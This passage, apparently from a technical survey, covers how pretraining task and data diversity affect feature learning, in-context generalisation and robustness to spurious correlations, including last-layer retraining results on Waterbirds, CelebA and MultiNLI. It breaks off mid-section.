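In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is 200 times lower for the second pair of tasks. Because the error bound is proportional to $1/\nu$ and falls with the square root of the sample size, making up for this would take about 40,000 times as many pretraining examples. That is too pessimistic for linear regression, as Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, show. They measure the error of the learned features by the sine of the largest angle between the true and learned feature spaces. With $d$ input variables and smallest non-zero eigenvalue $\lambda$, the best achievable error is of the order

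$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda^2n^2t}} .$$

When each task has plenty of examples, the first term dominates and 200 times as much data is enough. The second term dominates when $n$ is below about $1/\lambda$, which is 400 examples per task here. In that range, doubling the examples per task helps as much as quadrupling the number of tasks.

Cai and colleagues also consider a collection of $t$ tasks in which all but one use the same feature and the last uses another. The smallest eigenvalue is then $1/t$. As long as $t$ is not much larger than $n$, the error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. This doesn't depend on $t$, so adding more tasks that use the common feature doesn't help in learning the rare one.

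### One task with many classes

Zhao, Chen and Du (2022) show in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* that many classes can take the place of many tasks. This matters because the theory needs at least as many tasks as features, and most pretraining uses only one task or a few. The language model BERT, for example, learns by filling in missing words, a single classification task with about 30,000 possible answers and only 768 to 2,048 features, depending on the model. Each answer has its own weights in the last layer, and the smallest singular value of that layer serves as $\nu$. Classifying cats and dogs is much less informative, because with two classes the last layer computes only one weighted sum of the features.

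More classes are not always better if the total number of examples is fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, model a pretraining set as $K$ randomly chosen classes with $n$ examples each, $N=Kn$ in total. Their bound on the new task's error has the form

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt n}+\frac{B}{\sqrt K}+\frac{C}{\sqrt N}+D,$$

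where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ don't depend on the size or make-up of the pretraining set. With too few classes, the chosen ones may represent the new task poorly. With too many, each has too few examples. For fixed $N$ the bound is lowest at $K=(B/A)\sqrt N$, so a dataset four times as large should have twice as many classes and twice as many examples in each.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues pretrained small image networks on subsets of ImageNet and evaluated them with linear probing on six other datasets. They estimated the best ratio of classes to examples from three runs with 5,000 images each, then used that ratio to choose the number of classes for larger sets. The table shows the results for 50,000 images.

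| New task | Error with 1,000 classes | Error with the predicted number | Predicted number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (common objects) | 29.2% | 26.3% | 190 |
| FGVCAircraft (aircraft models) | 77.8% | 76.2% | 168 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 34.1% | 32.6% | 296 |
| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | 57.5% | 53.0% | 163 |
| Stanford40 (human actions) | 62.5% | 57.3% | 134 |
| StanfordDogs (dog breeds) | 65.0% | 60.2% | 158 |

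With 100,000 images, the average gain was smaller, about 1.8 points. The square-root rule also fits the results fairly well. It predicts that doubling the dataset multiplies the best number of classes by 1.41, and separate fits at the two dataset sizes give factors between 1.27 and 1.63. The exact number of classes matters little, because quite different numbers near the optimum gave similar errors.

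The trade-off disappears when a clustering algorithm divides the same images into more classes. More classes then lowered the error, in line with the theory, because finer labels add heads without removing any images. All these tests measured accuracy on new tasks. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues separately compared the effects of diversity and quantity on robustness to distribution shift.

### Nonlinear heads

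Diversity is much harder to achieve when the pretraining heads are nonlinear. Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, study heads that consist of a single ReLU unit, which outputs zero until its weighted input passes a threshold. They set the thresholds so high that a unit gives a nonzero output only when the feature vector points in nearly one particular direction. A task with such a head therefore gives information about only a small region of feature space. The number of these regions grows exponentially with the number of features, so at 20 features it can take on the order of a million tasks to cover them all. With fewer tasks, a wrong feature extractor can have no excess error on any pretraining task but fail on a new one.

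Nonlinearity in the new task is less of a problem. If the pretraining heads are linear and diverse, the guarantee extends to a new task whose head is a deeper network, because that network can start by computing several linear heads, each of which works well with the learned features.

In simulations, Xu and Tewari divided a fixed total of 4,000 pretraining labels among different numbers of outputs. More outputs gave lower error on the new task. When they made the pretraining head nonlinear, pretraining gave no significant benefit, and with two or three layers in the head it did some harm. Standard pretraining of classifiers uses a linear final layer, so it falls under the linear case.

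### Inputs that differ between tasks

The theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues concerns new tasks on familiar inputs, whereas a photo taken at night is a new input for an old task. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, drop the assumption that all tasks share one input distribution. For linear heads, they show that the diversity condition holds with

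$$\frac{1}{\nu}=\mu_X\,\mu_F .$$

The factor $\mu_F$ is smaller when the pretraining heads cover the new head better. In the example with two features, the heads $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give $\mu_F=2$ for the new task that needs ear shape, while $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ give $\mu_F=400$ for the same task. For a new head halfway between $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, those two heads give $\mu_F=1$, so poorly spread tasks can still prepare a model well for a similar task.

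The factor $\mu_X$ measures how well the pretraining inputs cover the new task's inputs, as seen through the possible extractors. It is 1 when the input distributions are the same. If their supports don't overlap, low pretraining error is generally no evidence about the new task, even if the heads are identical. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) finds the same two limits in a theory of dynamical systems: training can't recover a feature that no task uses, and it doesn't constrain features where there are no training inputs.

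Restricting the class of extractors can keep $\mu_X$ finite even when the training and test supports don't overlap. For linear extractors, $\mu_X$ depends only on the inputs' second moments. If the test inputs are the training inputs doubled, $\mu_X$ is 4, because doubling an input doubles a linear extractor's error and quadruples its squared error. Flexible networks have no such limit in general, but the gains on sketches that Kempf and colleagues found suggest that real networks may behave somewhat predictably outside their training data.

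Even if the pretraining tasks have good coverage and include night photos, the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy at night when cat and dog labels exist only for daytime photos. Pretraining may make the features accurate at night, but the theorem assumes that the new task's labelled examples come from the same distribution as its test data. A head fitted to daytime photos could still rely on the setting instead of the animal's shape.

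### Do trained networks behave this way?

In the clearest test of the theory, *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained transformers on 1 to 16 integer tasks, such as addition and reversing digits, with the same number of training steps each time. Linear models fitted to the frozen features to predict the answers to tasks left out of pretraining explained 0.20 of the variance with one pretraining task and 0.37 with 16. A similar experiment on permutations gave 0.21 with one task and about 0.30 with 8 or 16, but a network with random weights reached 0.22.

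The choice of pretraining tasks mattered more than their number. After pretraining on eight tasks, a model fine-tuned on 20 examples of "subtract one" got 72% of new cases right. One of the eight tasks was "add one", and without it accuracy fell to 17%. Pretraining on 16 tasks, again including "add one", gave only 21%, or 36% with twice as many training steps. The eight-task model also scored 8% on modular addition and 0% on sorting. These results roughly match the idea that a new task benefits only when pretraining has used the features it needs. The match is loose because fine-tuning updated all the layers, and removing "add one" also gave the remaining tasks more training.

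High pretraining accuracy doesn't ensure that the features will transfer. If an extractor gives two inputs the same features and a new task requires different answers for them, no head can get both right. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compared pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The networks in each pair scored almost the same on the original task, with an average gap of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. On new tasks with few labels, networks that had also learned to preserve distinctions relevant to such tasks scored 0.17 higher.

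The theory also assumes that a shared extractor exists, and the evidence for this is indirect. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) finds that training on several tasks makes the internal features of different networks more alike, although networks trained on a single task reach similar accuracy. Networks couldn't learn one of the tasks by itself, but they could learn it alongside any other task. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that fine-tuning largely keeps the main directions of the pretrained weight matrices, especially after pretraining on more data. This stability breaks down with random labels, which have no structure to share. Both results fit the assumption, but neither shows that one extractor is accurate for every task of interest.

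Some models succeed on tasks for which the theory offers little or no guarantee. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), transformers had to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Each rule was a direction in space, and pretraining used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the angle was small, the models failed on directions outside that range. Once the angle passed a threshold, they succeeded on all directions, including nearly opposite ones. Ma and colleagues' error bound for transformers is infinite in this case. The sudden change is also hard to predict from the smallest eigenvalue, which is above zero for any positive angle and grows gradually.

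### Measuring diversity in real pretraining data

$\nu$ is difficult to compute for a real pretraining set because it is defined over every possible extractor and every new task of interest. Zhang and colleagues propose a version for one extractor and one new task, which divides the average excess error on the pretraining tasks by the excess error on the new task. They prove that an estimate from labelled data converges to the right value if the labels have no noise, and expect the estimate to be biased if they do.

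Shimizu's test doesn't need the pretraining data, which users of a published model rarely have. It compares estimates based on several feature extractors trained on the same pretraining task from different random starting points. If pretraining determines the features that the new task needs, the estimates should agree up to sampling error, so a significant difference is evidence against transfer. Agreement is weaker evidence for transfer, since all the extractors could lack the same feature.

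Studies of large text collections usually measure the variety of the text itself. *Beyond Scale* (2023) uses a "diversity coefficient", which is the average distance between batches of text when each batch is represented as a vector by a method called Task2Vec. Models trained on text with a higher coefficient had lower loss on two varied web collections. The coefficient is not an estimate of $\nu$, because it does not depend on which features a new task needs.

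*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) compares French language models pretrained on texts chosen for diversity with models pretrained on texts chosen at random. On two tasks, the models pretrained on diverse texts did better when only the head was trained. This advantage shrank as the pretraining sets grew and was gone at the 400M size. When the whole network was fine-tuned, neither selection was clearly better. The theorem assumes a fixed extractor, so an advantage only in head-only training is consistent with it, but two tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

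## Can varied data change which rule a network learns?

Two rules can fit the same training data perfectly and still disagree on new inputs, like the cat-or-dog rule and its pixel-flipping variant. The coverage theorems give no guarantee in such a case, but the network still learns one of the rules. Varied training data can make it more likely to learn the more general one, even if the data contain nothing like the test inputs.

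### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, prove this for a small copying task. Each sequence consists of random tokens and a special trigger token that appears twice. The network must predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first. In training, the number of random tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. Call this number the gap, $\ell$. With a gap of 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the copied token is at position 5, and the second trigger is at position 9.

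Two rules get every training sequence right. The content rule finds the earlier trigger and copies the token after it, using an attention mechanism called an *induction head*. The positional rule copies the token halfway through the sequence. This works because equal gaps always put the answer at position $(T+1)/2$, where $T$ is the position of the second trigger.

The test sequences have unequal gaps. With gaps of 1 and 5, for example, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the token to copy is at position 3, and the positional rule picks position 5, which holds a random token. Training never includes unequal gaps, so the weight ratio is 0 no matter how many different gap lengths the training set contains.

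### The max-sum ratio

Let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with gap $\ell$. The *max-sum ratio* is

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

It is 1 if all sequences have the same gap, and smaller if the gaps vary. For gaps spread evenly over 1 to 4, it is $1/(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14)=0.48$. For 1 to 10 it is 0.34, and for 10 to 13 it is 0.28. Four long gaps count as more diverse than ten short ones because gaps of 10 and 13 contribute almost equally to the sum, while a gap of 1 contributes ten times as much as a gap of 10.

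The theorem covers a one-layer transformer trained with one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. When the number of different triggers, $N$, is small compared with the vocabulary, there are two thresholds, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, both of the order of $1/N$. The trained network copies the right token for every pair of gaps that fits into the maximum length if $R<\epsilon_1$, but fails on some sequences with unequal gaps if $R>\epsilon_2$. Kawata and colleagues prove this for unlimited data and for large finite samples.

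### Why variety weakens only the shortcut

Attention matches properties of the current token with properties of earlier tokens, using associations stored in one weight matrix. Here the properties are a token's position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. All weights start at zero, so attention initially spreads evenly over the $T$ tokens. Each training sequence then strengthens the associations that lead to the right token by an amount proportional to $1/T$, or roughly $1/(2\ell)$.

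A sequence with gap 3 strengthens a positional association from position 9 to position 5 and a content association from the trigger to any token that directly follows the same trigger. A sequence with gap 4 strengthens the same content association but a different positional one, from position 11 to position 6. The strength of the positional association for gap $\ell$ is therefore proportional to $q_\ell/\ell$, while the strength of the content association is proportional to the sum of $q_\ell/\ell$ over all gaps. The second trigger of a test sequence has only one position, so only one positional association applies to it, and even the strongest is only about $R$ times as strong as the content association.

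With $N$ triggers, each trigger needs its own content association and strengthens it in only $1/N$ of the sequences, but all the triggers strengthen the same positional associations. This makes the shortcut about $RN$ times as strong as the content rule, so the threshold is of order $1/N$. With three triggers, $RN$ is 1.44 for gaps of 1 to 4, 1.02 for 1 to 10, and 0.85 for 10 to 13. The exact dividing line could shift depending on constants that the theorem leaves unspecified.

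The network learns both associations from the start, and the stronger one determines its output. In image-like data, a spurious feature can instead suppress the core feature during training.

### The cost of longer sequences

When short gaps are included, reaching the threshold can require a very large range. Suppose there are ten triggers and the target is $R=0.1$. If the gaps start at 1 and each has an equal share, the range has to extend beyond 12,000, because $R$ falls only with the logarithm of the range. If the shortest gap is 10, a range of 10 to 26 is enough.

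However, the computation attention requires grows with the square of the sequence length. Kawata and colleagues therefore work out which distribution reaches $R=1/N$ with the least computation. The share of each gap should rise in proportion to its length, up to a gap of $N$. With ten triggers, the gaps from 1 to 10 get shares of 1/55, 2/55 and so on up to 10/55. The average squared gap is then 55, compared with 348 for an even spread over 10 to 26.

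In experiments with the one-layer network, Kawata and colleagues used evenly spread gaps from various ranges between 3 and 15. Wider ranges gave higher accuracy on unequal gaps, and more triggers required a wider range, as the theorem predicts. The network most often copied the halfway token, the mistake that results from the positional rule, when the range was narrow. A three-layer transformer, with all its weights trained together by a standard optimizer, showed the same trend but a more gradual transition.

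The one-layer network had an easier task because its input directly includes the identity of the previous token, which an ordinary transformer typically needs an extra layer to obtain. The theorem also assumes that the network receives absolute positions, and other ways of encoding position may allow other shortcuts.

### A test with larger networks

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports a similar effect in fully trained transformers with about 90 million parameters. The network is given three tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens, and has to continue the pattern. For example, the answer after "dog cat cat sun moon" is "moon".

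In the most biased training sets, half the tokens appeared only in the A role and the other half only in the B role. A network could then memorize each token's role and recognize the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with the first two. The test swapped the roles, so every token appeared in a role it had never had in training.

With 100 tokens, networks trained on the fully biased data failed this test, despite near-maximum accuracy on ordinary test data. With a larger vocabulary, they passed even after fully biased training, probably because more tokens mean more roles to memorize, while comparing tokens remains equally easy. Plain networks without attention also failed with 100 tokens and scored perfectly with 10,000.

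Training on more patterns also helped. Li and Webb shifted a network's internal activity from its typical state for one pattern to its typical state for another, then checked whether the answer changed to match. With 100 tokens and no role bias, it did so in 5% of cases after training on two patterns and in 95% after training on ten. They measured both rates when accuracy first reached 95%. The rate for two patterns also rose sharply after much longer training, so variety may partly determine how soon a network finds the general rule.

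### In-context learning beyond the training tasks

*In-context learning* means learning a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. Here, too, a network can learn a rule that is specialized to its training tasks or one that works more widely.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear tasks of the form $y=w^\top x$ plus noise. Each task had its own vector $w$ with eight entries, and the input contained up to 16 example pairs. The best predictor for the training tasks averages their vectors, with more weight on those that fit the examples better. The best predictor for all linear tasks is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

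The transformers' behaviour changed between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. With fewer tasks, training on more sequences per task brought them closer to the list-based predictor. With more tasks, it brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the list-based predictor would have had a lower training loss. These transformers solved new tasks well because they did not fully minimize that loss. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also finds signs of a critical level of diversity. An induction head produces the general predictions in that paper's transformers.

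Raventós and colleagues tested transformers on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* instead trained transformers only on tasks from a cap of the sphere of possible directions and tested them on tasks outside it. The transformers did about equally well in all directions once the cap's angle exceeded about 120 degrees, or about 135 degrees with noisy labels.

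The share of tasks that training covers cannot explain this threshold. A 120-degree cap makes up about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions but only 75% in three, yet the threshold was near 120 degrees in both cases. Reducing the network's depth from ten layers to two didn't change the threshold either. But with too few distinct training tasks, the networks failed even on new tasks inside the cap.

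As in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the networks succeeded only if they departed from the best predictor for the training distribution, because that predictor considers only tasks inside the cap. Specializing did help when the input contained few examples, and networks trained on narrow caps then beat least squares on tasks from their own cap.

### Tasks between the training tasks

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove that a trained network can succeed on some tasks that had zero probability density in training. For example, half the training tasks might use only the first five inputs and the other half only the next five. A task that uses all ten would never occur in training, but their theorem covers it.

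The theorem concerns linear attention, a simplified one-layer transformer. Its prediction for a new input $x$ has the form

$$\hat y = x^\top M c,\qquad c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i,$$

where $M$ is a matrix learned in training. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so $c$ approaches the task vector $w$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. The prediction is then right if $Mw=w$. The optimal $M$ leaves the vectors of both kinds of training task unchanged and, because it is linear, also leaves their sums unchanged. For long inputs, the error on every task in the span of the training tasks therefore falls to the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

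Outside the span, the optimal $M$ removes part of the task vector. If the span has $q$ dimensions and the new tasks lie at an angle $\theta$ to it, the error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

With $q=10$ and an angle of 30 degrees, this error is 2.5 above the noise. At 90 degrees it is 10 above the noise, the same as the error from always predicting 0. A six-layer GPT-2 behaved similarly in both cases. The condition resembles the one in the task-diversity account, where a new task must combine what the pretraining tasks use.

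The span condition can't explain the 120-degree threshold, because even a narrow cap contains directions that span the whole space. A deeper transformer can specialize to such a cap, but linear attention cannot because it applies the same $M$ to every task.

### When the specialized rule returns

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studies a case in which a network can learn both a general rule and a specialized one. Each document has one of $D$ topics, and a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $K$ words. The general rule predicts the next word from the word counts so far, with 1 added to each count. The specialized rule identifies which of the $D$ known topics the document has. It predicts better than the general rule on those topics but fails on new ones.

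For documents of $T$ words, the two rules become learnable at about

$$N_{\text{general}}\approx\frac{K^2}{2TG}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{special}}\approx\frac{DK}{T}$$

training documents, where $G$ is the average improvement in loss that the general rule gives over treating all words as equally likely. The numerators reflect the number of parameters each rule has to estimate. More topics delay the specialized rule but not the general one. With 32 words and documents of 128 words, specialization sets in at around 128 documents for 512 topics, and at four times as many documents for 2,048 topics. One-layer transformers followed both scales closely.

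In this theory, the specialized rule replaces the general one once there is enough data, unless a limit on the network or its training prevents it. Such a limit may explain why Raventós and colleagues found that more data favored the general rule above their threshold. They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold and that larger networks raised it. In the copying task, the shortcut fits the training data no better than the content rule does, so the network can learn the content rule even with unlimited data.

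### Limits and evidence from large language models

Variety within one kind of task does not automatically help with another kind. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on linear functions and tested it on quadratic ones. With enough examples in the prompt, its error approached that of a linear model fitted to the same examples. Training on a greater variety of linear functions didn't change this.

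They also gave Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, a made-up task that assigned words to ten labels through a random linear map. Accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. The task was learnable in principle, since a GPT-2 trained on it did well. Llama-3-8B did much better when the queried word and its label appeared earlier in the input.

The evidence that training data affect which rule large language models learn is less direct. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models use sentence structure or superficial cues when they learn a language task from examples. The composition of the pretraining text and the type of further training explained more of the differences between models than size did, and models pretrained on code generalized better. But code differs from ordinary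 text in many ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of code itself.

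## Does a network trained on a spurious correlation still contain the right features?

In the copying task, networks that gave wrong answers had still learned the content rule, but the positional rule was stronger. The same may be true of image classifiers trained on data with a spurious feature. According to this hypothesis, ERM teaches the feature extractor both the core and spurious features, and the classifier fails because its head gives the spurious feature too much weight.

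### A wrong head on the right features

The cat-and-dog example shows how this can happen. Let $s$ and $c$ be the features for setting (right in 90% of the training photos) and shape (right in 85%), each equal to 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Under the same assumptions as before, the head that best fits the training data computes

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}\;s+\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\;c\ \approx\ 2.20\,s+1.73\,c$$

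and answers "cat" if the result is positive. For an outdoor cat whose shape the network has identified correctly, the result is about −0.5, so the answer is "dog", even though the features contain the evidence for "cat". The classifier gets every outdoor cat wrong. Its *worst-group accuracy*, which is its accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst, is therefore 0%.

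Suppose someone refits only the head, on photos in which half the cats and half the dogs are indoors. The setting no longer predicts the label, so its weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, while the weight on shape stays at 1.73. Accuracy is then 85% in every group, with the same extractor. If the extractor had kept only the setting, no head could have done better than guessing on these photos.

Real features behave similarly on Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines photos of birds with land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) used fixed features from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained only on ImageNet. A head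 trained on the Waterbirds training set had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, compared with about 83% for a head trained on about as many images with balanced backgrounds.

Deleting the spurious features doesn't work nearly as well. When Darbinyan and colleagues kept only the 100 features that responded most to the bird and least to the background, worst-group accuracy rose to just 67.7%. Many features mix bird and background information, so a new head has to combine them in a way that cancels out the background.

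### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, use this idea both as a remedy and as a test of what networks learn. After training the whole network with ERM on the biased data, they discard the head and freeze the feature extractor. They run held-out images through the extractor and draw a balanced set from them, with as many images from each group as the smallest group contains. They then fit a new linear head to the features of this set by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

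A linear head can only combine features that the extractor already provides. If the new head classifies waterbirds on land correctly, the features must contain information about the birds themselves. The balanced set is too small to have supplied this information. It has about 500 images for Waterbirds, and a network trained on it from scratch reached only 35.6% worst-group accuracy.

In the two main tests, retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photos in which the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell by about four points on both datasets. Some loss is expected because the spurious feature helps on the training distribution.

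A new head can use information that the original head ignored, so these results alone don't show that the original network used the core feature. Another experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that it did. They tested networks with their original heads on images of birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network whose training images all had matching backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94%. The score a network gave a full image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as in the formula for cats and dogs. The networks did use the bird, but a conflicting background could outweigh it.

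All these networks started from ImageNet weights, however, so they may have brought their bird features with them.

### Very simple spurious features

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to recognize. The bottom half determines the label, and shows a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. When each top digit always appeared with the same label in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. With a new head, they still did well on the digit and clothing datasets, but not on the vehicle dataset.

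As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks on the top halves alone, then fitted a new head on full images. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles, although these networks had learned their features without seeing a bottom half. Features that separate a 0 from a 1 evidently also help to separate a coat from a dress. When the correlation in the full images was perfect, only the digit networks trained on them clearly beat this control, with 99% against 92%. For clothes and vehicles, there is no sign that training on full images taught the networks anything about the bottom half.

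This changed when just 1% of the training images broke the correlation. A new head then beat the control on all three datasets and came close to the best achievable accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to sort coloured digits into five classes, varying how strongly each class was correlated with its own colour. With no correlation, worst-group accuracy was 94.5%. With a 95% correlation, it was 40.8%, and a new head raised it to 91.6%. With a perfect correlation, a new head raised it from 0% to 77.3%, but some of that gain may again come from features that the networks learned for another purpose.

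### Training without the rare groups

In a further test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the extractor without the rare groups and used those groups only to fit the new head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group, it rose from 8.4% to 66.5%.

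These results don't show that networks learn core features from perfectly correlated data alone. The Waterbirds, CivilComments and CelebA networks were all pretrained. The correlation in the CelebA data was also imperfect. With the blond men removed, every blond person was a woman, but about three quarters of the women were not blond. A network that used gender alone to label every woman blond would have misclassified most of them.

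On CelebA, leaving the rare group, blond men, out of the extractor's training even helped. When the extractor trained on them and the new head reused images from the same training set, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that an extractor gives different features to rare images it has already fitted than to new ones, so a head fitted to the old images is less suited to new ones. The method therefore normally fits the head on held-out data.

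### New heads for unseen domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about domains missing entirely from training. They used benchmarks with the same classes in several domains, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on all but one domain, froze its features, and fitted a new head on labelled examples from every domain, including the missing one. They then tested the network with its new head on other images from that domain.

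The new head improved on the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. It was usually about as accurate as a network with all its layers trained on every domain, but was about five points worse on a few domains. Fine-tuning on the other domains must have made the features more useful for the missing one, because new heads trained on the ImageNet features without fine-tuning did not reliably do well.

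Rosenfeld and colleagues call their procedure "cheating" because it uses labels from the new domain, which are normally unavailable. They also propose a method that doesn't need these labels. It aligns the features of the training domains, then fits one head to all of them. Compared with an ordinary head on the same features, this method gained about three points on each domain of the Office-Home benchmark. On the PACS benchmark, the differences ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.8. Good features for a new domain are therefore of limited use without a way to find the right head.

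Refitting the head sometimes corrects only a small part of a network's reliance on a spurious feature. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture. When shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 follows shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its head on images with their original textures removed, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images gives 81.4%.

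### Does robust training give better features?

If the head is the main problem, methods designed to resist spurious correlations may work mostly by improving the head. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining the heads of networks trained with several methods. One of these methods, group DRO, minimizes the loss on the group where the model does worst, and needs a group label for every training example. The table gives worst-group accuracies. FMOW is a set of satellite images grouped by region, and the task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither.

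| Dataset | ERM | ERM, new head | Group DRO | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Group DRO has a large advantage over ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, but once both networks have new heads, they differ by less than two points on every dataset, and ERM is ahead on two of the five. A new head hardly improves the group DRO networks except on FMOW, where the held-out and test images come from later years than the training images.

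The choice of network and pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and found that networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after getting a new head. The best result on Waterbirds was 97.2%, from a large ConvNext network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. On MultiNLI, replacing the language model BERT-Base with the stronger DeBERTa-Large raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 84.8%.

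### How much of this comes from pretraining?

Both papers also compare pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch. The figures below are worst-group accuracies after fitting a new head on balanced data. The Waterbirds and CelebA figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the MultiNLI figures come from Izmailov and colleagues.

| Dataset | Trained from scratch | Pretrained only | Pretrained, then trained on the task |
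|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53.9% | 88.7% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 85.0% | 73.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 45.4% | 37.4% | 73.8% |

Waterbirds, the best-known example, is weak evidence that ERM learns core features from biased data. Pretrained features score 88.7% without any training on the task, while a network trained from scratch does only slightly better than guessing. One ConvNext network scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues point out that its pretraining classes include many of the same types of bird, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

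The CelebA results support the hypothesis much better, because a network trained from scratch reaches 85.0%. This is probably partly because CelebA has about 163,000 training images, 34 times as many as Waterbirds.

But a large training set isn't always enough. MultiNLI has about 206,000 sentence pairs, and a BERT network trained on them from scratch reached only 45.4%, where guessing would give 33%. The spurious feature in this dataset is the presence of words such as "never", which often appear in contradictory pairs. A linear head detected these words with 94.9% worst-group accuracy from the features of the network trained from scratch, compared with 83.6% from those of the pretrained network. Without pretraining, the network represented the spurious feature well and the core feature poorly. Pretraining therefore sometimes supplies a core feature that training on the task would not have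 produced and that a new head cannot replace.

### Why retraining seemed to help for free

In 2023 Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the head helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data, and called this a "free lunch". The hypothesis about the head does not predict this improvement. In the cat-and-dog example, refitting the head on photos with the same 90% correlation would give the same weights, 2.20 and 1.73.

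Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that two known effects combined to make retraining work. One is *neural collapse*, in which long training squeezes the features of all training examples in a class towards a single point. The common groups would dominate that point and so bias the head. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new head trained on them would do better. The second effect is that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the *maximum-margin* solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Under certain conditions, this boundary also gives the best worst-group accuracy.

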